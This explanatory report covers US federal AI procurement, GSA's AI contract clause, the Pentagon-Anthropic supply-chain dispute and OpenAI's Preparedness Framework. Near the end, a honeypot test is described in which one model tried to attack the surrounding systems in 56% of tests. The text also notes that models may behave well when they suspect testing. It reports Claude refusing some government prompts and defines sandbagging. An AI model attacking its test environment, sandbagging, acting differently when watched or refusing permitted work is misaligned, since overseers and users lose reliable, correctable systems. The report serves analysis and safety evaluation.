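| Grok for Government Teams | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 | Federal agencies |
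| Perplexity Enterprise Pro for Government | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 | Federal agencies |

OpenAI's deal began on October 1, 2026 and runs for 27 months. GSA (2026) said the deal has no platform fee, minimum order or spending commitment. OpenAI also waived a licence fee of $15 per user per month, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. The new Claude deal has no minimum either and covers the API as well as the products for staff.

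Suppose each of the benefits agency's 10,000 staff uses 5 million tokens a month, at an assumed average list price of $5 per million. The agency would use 600 billion tokens a year, and metered billing would come to $3 million at list price. A 50% discount would cut that to $1.5 million, and a 40% discount to $1.8 million. The waived OpenAI licence fee would save the agency another $1.8 million a year, more than either token discount.

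The average can hide a few very heavy users. The fifty-step agent task described earlier uses about five million tokens. If 500 of the staff ran it every working day, they would each use about 100 million tokens a month. The agency's bill at half price would then be $2.9 million instead of $1.5 million, even though the other 95% of its staff used no more than before. Tracy Woo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, has warned of this problem, and Gartner, another research firm, says developers are not open enough about how they count tokens for agencies to predict their costs (both reported in The Vanguard USA's *GSA and Anthropic set 40% Claude discount under OneGov* (2026)). GSA tells agencies to set usage limits and review their consumption regularly. Its guide still says that AI services are typically billed like other software subscriptions, but this is less and less true of the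 two largest offers.

GSA said in September that OneGov had saved the government about $1.68 billion, including $1.4 billion from AI deals. By late October it put the AI savings at about $1.6 billion. The September AI figure comes to $400 for each of the roughly 3.5 million federal employees who GSA says gained access. GSA did not explain in its announcement how it calculated the savings. If it compared the $1 offers with list prices, it counted as savings many seats that agencies would never have bought at full price.

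Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) estimates that the new Claude discount will save the government $1 billion. At 40% off, saving $1 billion implies that governments would pay $1.5 billion for Claude usage with a list price of $2.5 billion, so the estimate is also a sales forecast. An agency that paid $1 for the tool one year and $600,000 the next will find it hard to see the $400,000 discount as a saving.

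### Depending on a supplier

Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's office for buying IT products, said in August 2026 that OneGov prices would "eventually increase", according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*. By the time prices rose, the benefits agency would have fitted its work around one model. It could move its files to another supplier, but it would have to rewrite its instructions for the new model, reconnect the case system, retrain staff, repeat its tests and perhaps get a new security approval. The supplier knows that the agency would probably stay if the increase cost less than switching.

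The metered discounts give some protection, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's last until the end of 2028 or later. But they are percentages off the list price. If a developer raises that price, or starts to split the same text into more tokens, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.7, the agency's bill rises too unless its contract says otherwise. Prices can also fall, as Anthropic's did in the third quarter of 2026.

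Some agencies avoid the problem by using several suppliers. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs human resources for the government, gave every employee six tools: Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Grok, ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity. MeriTalk's *OPM Gives Every Employee Access to 6 AI Tools Through OneGov* reports that Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, wants staff to be able to move to whichever tool is best and suppliers to compete for the agency's business every day. This was affordable when each tool cost about a dollar, and it may remain so because a metered deal without a minimum costs nothing when nobody uses it. But the agency still has to approve, secure and support every tool, and a small agency may not have the staff.

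By contrast, the Department of Health and Human Services announced in October that it intended to award a contract for Claude without competition, according to a Nextgov report cited by The Vanguard USA. An agency can have good reasons for this, such as work it has already built on one model, but it loses its best means of negotiating a lower price.

### GSA's contract clause

Before 2026, agencies buying AI through GSA mostly relied on ordinary contract terms and whatever terms the seller offered. In March 2026, GSA published a draft clause for AI contracts that would have banned AI components made or controlled by non-American entities. It would also have given the government a licence to use AI systems "for any lawful Government purpose". Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the next version dropped this wording. After heavy criticism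 from industry, GSA issued a revised draft on June 17 and held a public hearing on July 14.

According to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), speakers at that hearing objected to the draft on six broad topics. GSA received more than 75 written comments over the summer and issued the final clause on September 28. The final clause addressed some of the objections but not others.

One objection concerned who has to obey the clause. The June draft assigned duties to four kinds of company: those that develop a model, host it, adapt it for a customer, or deliver it to users. Speakers pointed out that a company like Google could fall into all four groups, with duties that overlapped or conflicted. They also said that a contractor using a downloaded model often has no contract with the model's publisher, so it can't pass duties on to the publisher. The final clause instead applies to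 subcontractors that handle government data, roughly as the chipmaker Nvidia had proposed.

The clause also exempts "fully open" models from the terms on foreign control that contractors must pass down, but a model qualifies only if its weights, code and training data are all public. Mozilla's count of open releases suggests that hardly any strong downloadable model would qualify. Sellers of closed American models probably benefit, because they can sign the terms themselves. Contractors must use American systems as far as they can, and disclose whether anyone has altered the model to satisfy a foreign government.

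Political neutrality was the most contentious topic. A July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". GSA's June draft would have required models to be neutral and nonpartisan, and let the government test them against undisclosed benchmarks. Speakers said there was no objective standard for neutrality, and that a contractor could be penalised for the behaviour of a model it had not built. Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir also raised major concerns in writing, and Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. The final clause requires "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective when users ask for facts.

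GSA kept the right, however, to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend the use of a model at any time without giving a reason. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means and fears that officials could use the phrase to reject suppliers whose content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another civil liberties group, thinks officials could still pressure a supplier but have less room to do so under the shorter clause. This seems right, because "reasonable efforts" is a much weaker demand than neutrality. The right to suspend a model still gives the government considerable leverage in any dispute with a supplier.

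GSA accepted more of the objections on data. The government owns what its staff send to a model and what the model returns. Contractors may not train on that material unless the contract expressly allows it. They must keep it apart from other customers' data and delete it when the contract ends. The March draft also counted logs and metadata as government property, but industry objected and the final version leaves them out. The clause separately defines "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works. For example, a sudden rise in questions about one country's banks could reveal a planned sanctions case, even if no single question did. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, had proposed a similar test at the July hearing.

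Despite industry objections, the clause overrides a supplier's terms of service wherever the two conflict. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) predicts that suppliers will keep objecting, since many had planned to sell to the government on their usual terms. For agencies, this precedence is one of the clause's main advantages. The insurer described earlier has to accept most of the developer's terms as written, while an agency starts with better terms that the developer cannot override.

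Speakers had also called the deadlines for reporting changes to a model impractical. The final clause still gives contractors seven days to tell the government about a change that materially weakens the model's safeguards, makes its answers worse or increases bias. Contractors must report security incidents that may affect government data within 72 hours and send daily updates until they resolve them. A report made under FedRAMP's rules can count, which saves some contractors from filing twice. Contractors that resell another company's model may struggle with these duties because, as Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out, they depend on the developer to tell them what has changed.

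A model that works in several steps must also give users a summary of the steps it recorded. At the hearing, some speakers argued that summaries could give a false sense of security and asked for access to the full reasoning. GSA kept the summary requirement. If a model wrongly recommends stopping someone's benefits, a summary might show that it opened the income records and compared them with the limit. That would let a caseworker check the right page, but it would not show why the model misread the figure or whether it will do so again.

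The clause took effect on October 19, 2026 for new GSA solicitations, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. It covers purchases in which the language model is a material feature and handles government data, so it does not apply to a contractor that uses AI only in its own back office. The contractors' association PSC (2026) asked for a phased start, but GSA allowed three weeks. For now the clause is a "class deviation", a departure from GSA's regulations that works as policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it permanent. GSA still has to complete formal rulemaking, including another round of public comment.

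GSA planned to add the clause to its schedule contracts in an update due on November 6, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026), published on November 17, still described the addition as planned, so an agency buying through the schedule should check whether its seller's contract contains the clause.

### How many staff have access, and how many use it

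OneGov's main achievement so far is access. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders for its AI offers, which made the tools available to about 3.4 million people. The number who use them is harder to find. OpenAI told FedScoop in August that it had more than 1 million users in federal, state and local government. In September FedScoop reported, citing OpenAI, that more than 1 million government employees had access to ChatGPT. If the two figures describe the same people, at least one of the descriptions, as users or as people with access, is wrong.

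Anthropic reports that about 500 government organisations use Claude, that weekly users of Claude for Government have grown about eightfold since February, and that usage in federal civilian agencies has grown about twentyfold in a year. It gives no starting numbers, and growth from a small base can look large. The $1 price was also available during that year, so some of the increase reflects staff trying a tool that cost their agency almost nothing.

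OPM's evidence is better because it comes from the agency's own usage records. Starr said that more than 70% of OPM employees actively use at least one of the six tools. That is well above the 41% of American workers who said in late 2025 that they used generative AI for work, though OPM is a small agency that encourages its staff to use the tools. Starr did not say how often an employee must open a tool to count as an active user.

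The largest federal deployment is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and was meant for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) reported 1.5 million users in June, and *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported almost 1.7 million at the start of July, a little over half of the intended audience. If these figures count everyone who has ever signed in, they include people who used the portal only once.

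On August 31 the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to its generative AI portal, which already offered Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Officials had also planned to add Claude, but a dispute with Anthropic over military use stopped them. All three models have cleared Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's security level for sensitive but unclassified data. The Pentagon expects staff to use its version of ChatGPT for documents on planning, policy, logistics and administration, so most of this use is probably ordinary office work.

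OMB requires civilian agencies to inventory their uses of AI each year. In a July 2025 report, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) compared the inventories of 11 agencies and found that AI uses had grown from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and generative AI uses from 32 to 282. These counts predate the OneGov offers, so they miss the period when access spread fastest. They also leave out the Pentagon. Each use is counted once whatever its size, so a chatbot open to a whole department and a program that sorts one office's email could each appear as a single line.

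### What agencies say they gain

Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said in November that an agent built with Army soldiers at Fort Campbell had cut the time for a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, MeriTalk reported. A second agent, built for the White House's World Cup task force, cut the time to write a report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Hetrick's team sat with the people who did the work and built tools for their particular tasks, so it is plausible that the tools could save a lot of time.

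Hetrick's team built the agents, though, and nobody outside it appears to have timed the work. The value also depends on how often the task comes up. Saving 85 hours once a year frees about two weeks of one person's time, while saving them every week would free two full-time staff. The figures don't show how much time staff spent building the agent or checking its output. The developers METR studied misjudged their own speed, which is a reason to measure the time saved rather than rely on impressions.

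The State Department's estimate is lower. Gary Barret, who leads its AI training, estimated that StateChat, the department's in-house AI tool, saves each user about two hours a week on average, or 5% of a 40-hour week. He also warned against judging the tools by time saved alone, and wants staff to say whether the tools improve their work. For a benefits agency, a better measure would be how many claims it decides and how many of those decisions it later has to correct.

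Joe Croghan, an informatics director at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), said that NIH had moved away from tools for personal productivity towards applications built for a particular purpose. Croghan thinks that asking staff how they could use AI is a mistake, because they don't know, and that technical teams should look for the points where work gets stuck. This view fits the evidence from businesses, which seem to need to change a process to get much out of a model. It also seems to weaken the case for buying every employee a login, unless the logins help staff find those points.

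### Uses that affect people's rights and safety

In M-25-21, OMB requires more from agencies when they use "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights or safety. A use can still be high-impact even if a person approves the decision. Recommending which claims to refuse would probably qualify, particularly if caseworkers accept nearly every recommendation, but drafting a routine letter usually would not.

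Before relying on a system for a high-impact use, an agency must test it and write an assessment of its likely effects. It must then monitor the system, train the people who operate it, make sure a person can step in, and give those affected a way to appeal. OMB gave agencies until April 2026 to do this or stop the use, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver. The weak point is that each agency decides for itself whether a use is high-impact, and it can avoid much of this work by calling a system an assistant.

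These duties fall on the agency even though the developer built the model. The benefits agency can test whether Claude or ChatGPT treats similar claims alike, but it cannot inspect the weights or the training data, and it would have to test again when the developer changed the model. The GSA clause should help because it requires a contractor to report material changes that make a model worse. But an agency that relies on the report alone could spend a week making decisions with the altered model before learning of the change.

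Auditors have found agencies struggling with more basic matters. Officials told GAO for its 2025 report that they had difficulty complying with existing federal policies, finding enough technical staff and money, and keeping their own rules on generative AI up to date. In January 2026 the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs warned that the department's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks to patients from the AI chat tools its clinicians used with patients' information. Such tools can leave important facts out of medical summaries. Without a record of these errors, the health service could not tell whether they were isolated or part of a pattern that should have made it stop using the tools.

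## The dispute over who sets limits on military use

The Pentagon left Claude off GenAI.mil because it could not agree with Anthropic on who decides how the military may use the model. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out two uses, and the Pentagon wanted no limits beyond the law. The dispute led to a government-wide ban, a supply-chain risk designation and two lawsuits. Anthropic has so far won one of the lawsuits and lost the other.

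### How the talks failed

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than ordinary customers get, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the ruling in one of the two lawsuits. The military could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding. With those limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, made an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

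That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic that to join GenAI.mil it would have to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spent three months exchanging emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. On January 9, 2026, during these talks, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services, which left Michael little room to grant an exception.

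Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's abilities and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would have a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

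### The ban and the two designations

On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it. Taken literally, this would have barred military suppliers from buying Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

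Within days, GSA took Claude off its testing platform USAi, OPM blocked it, and the Treasury and the State Department began to remove it. A company with a multi-million-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a competitor's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

Hegseth made the formal designations on March 3, under two laws. Congress wrote both to keep compromised technology out of government systems, but defined the danger differently in each.

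| | Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national-security system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage covered technology, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
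| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Outcome so far | Struck down on August 27, 2026 | Upheld on September 25, 2026, by 2 to 1 |

Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, that it had demanded a role in approving operations, and that it had become increasingly hostile in the press. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

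Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. It had to split its case because a company excluded under the 2018 Act takes its challenge to the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin blocked the government-wide ban and the Section 3252 designation on March 26 and struck them down on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Hegseth had attacked the company's "rhetoric" and "arrogance", and Michael's memo tied the growing risk to Anthropic's statements in the press. The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected this, partly because the Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's limits for two years without calling them a security risk.

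Lin also found that the government should have warned Anthropic and let it respond before acting. A response would have mattered because the memo misdescribed the technology. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it cannot see, change or shut down Claude once the model is on the Pentagon's systems, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government then stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and argued instead that the company might hide a flaw in a future version.

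Section 3252 did not fit the case either, in Lin's view, because Congress had aimed it at covert sabotage and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters named none. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while negotiating the contract. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for telling contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic.

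However, Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal the ruling.

### The appeals court's ruling

The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic. On April 8 it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act while the case was pending. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports that the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against the danger of courts managing military technology during an active conflict.

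In September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. Their decision depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic argued that Congress had meant hostile acts, because Congress listed the word alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously". Katsas read it neutrally, to mean arranging, operating or controlling. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse some tasks. The judges had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but thought the law was concerned with what the company did, not why (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

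Katsas also thought the Pentagon's fears were reasonable. Claude had already refused tasks from government users, and there was a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his concern that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" as expected.

The evidence in California makes these incidents look less serious. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The overseas dispute seems to be one in which an Anthropic executive raised questions with a software supplier about a use of Claude. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

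The majority rejected Anthropic's other arguments too. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that Katsas accepted the Pentagon's preference to stop using Claude altogether rather than check each system that used it. He found that the need for speed justified hearing Anthropic's objections after the Pentagon acted. On free speech, he concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The Pentagon had tolerated the company's public advocacy for years and had kept negotiating after Amodei published essays calling for limits on AI.

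Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it, as covering only deliberate subversion or deception. Under a broader reading, she warned, the government could label any contractor a security threat for enforcing a lawful restriction that officials disliked. According to the *National Law Review*, the majority's reading might make a software company a supply-chain risk just because it can cut off customers who don't pay, since it could also "deny" the government a service.

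The two courts' readings of the law are compatible because Congress worded the two statutes differently, and Katsas said he had no quarrel with Lin's reading of Section 3252. But the judges disagreed about the government's motive. Lin thought it had punished a critic, while Katsas thought it had dropped a supplier over a contract term. Hegseth's posts are strong evidence for Lin's view, but the threat came only after months of failed talks, which supports Katsas's. The government probably had both motives, which would explain why Hegseth went beyond ending the contract and tried to cut Anthropic off from every military supplier.

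The judges also disagreed about Anthropic's control over its model. Lin found that the limits in the Pentagon's contract were only promises that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce, while Katsas thought it could enforce them through training. Lin's view describes a model already delivered, which Anthropic cannot alter, and Katsas's describes the next version, since Anthropic decides what that version will tend to refuse. The Pentagon's tests would probably catch an open refusal of a common task, but might miss one that appears only in rare conditions. The same is true of every developer's models, though, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model.

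On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing by either the same three judges or the full court. It argues that the panel turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that covers every contractor, excused Hegseth's failure to give notice, departed from the court's earlier due process decisions, and ignored direct evidence of retaliation (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On November 18, the government urged the full court to refuse, saying the case raised no broadly important questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

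The full D.C. Circuit has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably hear Anthropic's case. By early December it had not announced a decision.

### Who should decide

The Pentagon can make a strong case without calling Anthropic a saboteur. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can ban a weapon or refuse to fund it, but Amodei is not an elected official. Commanders also need to know before an operation that their tools will work, and a crew facing an incoming missile has no time to call Anthropic for permission. Michael told the California court that, at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits.

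Not buying Claude might not have been enough to solve the problem, because defence contractors build it into their own products. Lin answered that ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts with suppliers the government has barred. But the rule Lin cited exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, which probably include some software built on Claude.

The Pentagon's public statements are less consistent than its legal argument. Its top spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on X in late February that the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's two limits would have restricted the department little in practice, and the dispute was about authority. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael saying in November that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons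 development. But the record in California shows that Anthropic had offered to drop everything except the two limits, so Michael may have been describing older terms.

Anthropic justifies its limits on weapons use by saying that it knows how its model fails. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Similarly, a tyre maker that refuses to approve a car tyre for aircraft is not interfering with the air force.

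It argues that a promise to obey the law offers little protection against surveillance where the law is out of date. An official may be free to read one person's public posts, but a model could read everyone's, match them with location records bought from data brokers, and produce a file on each American. This might break no rule, because lawmakers assumed nobody had the staff to do it. The usual remedy is for Congress to change the law. Until it does, a company can decline to sell for such a purpose without imposing anything on the public, but setting conditions on a tool the military already depends on gives the company real power over policy.

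The Pentagon had alternatives, and Amodei offered several times to help it move to another supplier. At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government unhappy with a model can choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). This is a good argument about the military's own purchases, where even Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers. It is weaker for Claude inside other companies' products, where the Pentagon needs some way to keep it out. A contract clause for the systems concerned might have been enough, but Hegseth never explained why he had ruled out such measures.

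### What other developers accepted

OpenAI, Google and xAI supply models to GenAI.mil. OpenAI's and xAI's models joined the portal in August, after Hegseth's January order, so under that order their contracts should allow any lawful use. Google's Gemini joined in December 2025, a month before the order, so its original contract may have had different wording. Hegseth said other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns, which suggests that they accepted the "any lawful use" term with little resistance, but he said this to put pressure on Anthropic.

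OpenAI announced its deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer". In an internal memo that leaked a few days later, Amodei called this "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about it. Amodei was writing about a rival that had just taken his company's place, so the memo is poor evidence of what the layer does.

If OpenAI's layer can block requests, it would give the company more practical control than Anthropic had. The military version of Claude records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the system can't stop the model, so Anthropic had no way to enforce the written promise it asked for. A developer could instead accept "any lawful use" in a contract and still limit its model through filters or training. On Katsas's reading of the 2018 Act, filters and training would count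 as manipulation too, so OpenAI, Google and xAI would have less legal protection in a dispute with the Pentagon than they may have assumed.

If a contract's only restriction is "lawful use," statutes and the Pentagon's own policies set the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Only Congress can change a statute, but Pentagon officials can rewrite a policy themselves, and the company might not hear of it.

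### Why Anthropic could still sign a government-wide deal

Anthropic signed its discounted agreement with GSA on October 27, a month after losing in the D.C. Circuit. It could do so because the surviving designation covers only the Pentagon's systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon, and Trump's separate order to all agencies had been blocked by Lin since March. GSA is a civilian agency, so it could make Claude available to other civilian bodies, Congress, the courts, and state and local governments.

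Relations had also improved. In April, officials were discussing Mythos with the company, and news reports said that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it. In September, Trump had Amodei to dinner, Business Today reported. But on November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said on CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities".

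Anthropic's figures suggest that civilian agencies came back quickly, because weekly users have grown eightfold since February, the month of the ban. If Anthropic measured its starting point after February 27, some of that growth is staff regaining access they had just lost. Nearly all the growth came after March 26, when Lin's injunction stopped agencies from enforcing the ban. The figures therefore show that the ban did little lasting damage to Anthropic's civilian business once a court had blocked it, but they don't show what would have happened without the injunction.

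The effect on military business is harder to judge. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Katsas doubted that the designation had hurt the company more than an ordinary contract termination would have, since investors reportedly valued it at more than $900 billion by then. Lin thought that growth after the injunction was weak evidence of what the measures would have done.

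The designation bars defence contractors from using Claude "as part of the performance" of a Pentagon contract, but it is unclear whether that covers, for example, an accounting program built on Claude that handles the contract's bills. The *National Law Review* predicts that some contractors will drop Anthropic's products altogether to avoid the risk. Anthropic would then lose business that Hegseth had no legal power to prohibit.

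## How the developers' safety frameworks work

Developers' safety frameworks are rules they write for themselves about when a model is too dangerous to release, or to keep training without stronger protection. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies each promised to publish one. The frameworks were voluntary at first, but California, New York and the European Union have since started to require them.

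The frameworks cover only extreme harm. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An agent that overpays insurance claims by $1 million falls far below that threshold, so developers handle such failures through usage policies and ordinary testing.

### One danger, step by step

Most developers name a dangerous ability, set a threshold for it, test new models against it, match safeguards to the result, decide whether to go ahead, and publish an account. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its policy, shows how this works for cyberattacks.

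OpenAI tracks an ability only if it meets five criteria. The ability must be measurable and have a plausible route to severe harm. The harm must be severe, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreparable. Three abilities qualified: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI studies five others without full thresholds, including nuclear weapons and sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could. It stopped tracking persuasion because it did not think the risk fit its definition of severe harm. The requirement that harm be immediate or irreparable tends to exclude anything that damages a society slowly.

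OpenAI set two thresholds, High and Critical, for each ability it tracks. A model reaches High if it would greatly increase an existing danger, and Critical if it would create a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a High model can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, or automate the search for useful flaws and ways to exploit them. A criminal gang could use such a model to run hundreds of familiar attacks at once.

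A model can reach the Critical cyber threshold in two ways. The first is that, with tools, it can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" "without human intervention". A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The second is that it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only "a high level desired goal", such as stopping a bank's payments.

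OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, because a determined attacker may find ways around the refusals. It runs this version on its highest settings with the best supporting software available. It treats the result as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, since people often find better ways to use a model after its release. Automated tests come first. If the scores reach levels OpenAI set in advance, or the evidence is unclear, its advisers can ask for "deep dives", such as work by human experts.

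OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score cannot show how far a model's ability exceeds the test, and OpenAI also worried that Astra had seen the flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only between June and August 2026, all in V8, the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. Astra succeeded far more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol and used fewer tokens. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

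Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that could run commands on the computer as soon as a user opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary account full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, the first model it had placed at that level. The threshold requires success against "many" systems, and it is unclear from these two examples how many OpenAI had in mind. Applying terms like "many" and "hardened" takes a good deal of judgement.

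OpenAI then matches safeguards to the rating. For each way the harm could occur, it picks a safeguard, a way to measure it and a score the safeguard must reach. It plans separately for a malicious user and for a model that does harm on its own. For a High cyber rating, OpenAI requires protection against theft of the weights. It also requires that safeguards against misuse be in place before release, and that safeguards against the model's own actions be in place before large-scale internal use. For a Critical rating, it requires safeguards during development too, even if it never intends to release the model.

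One of OpenAI's tests of the second danger used "honeypots", tempting targets that a model should leave alone. Researchers gave models the hardest tasks from a hacking test and left a way to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but a model might also behave well because it suspects it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on this kind of behaviour in tests and in training.

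An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders, who decide. For major releases, OpenAI publishes the scope of its tests, the results for each tracked ability and its reasons for going ahead, though it may redact details. OpenAI published Astra's full system card on September 3, 2026, the day it released the model, so most outsiders could examine the evidence only once customers had access.

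### What a Critical rating requires

OpenAI's April 2025 rule for Critical models was that it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level. It had not yet done so, and it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue. It confirmed the rating on September 1 and released the model two days later under the 2025 framework, which it had not yet updated.

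On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped all of Astra's development until it had written a Critical standard. OpenAI could reply that the new controls were that standard, since it described them publicly and judged that they reduced the risk enough. The framework's wording allows either reading, which is a weakness in a rule meant for the most dangerous models. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early critique in the newsletter ailabwatch, called the 2025 version clearly better than the first but underspecified. The sections on safeguards generally did not say how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked, so the newsletter did not consider the policy much of a commitment.

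### The clause on rivals

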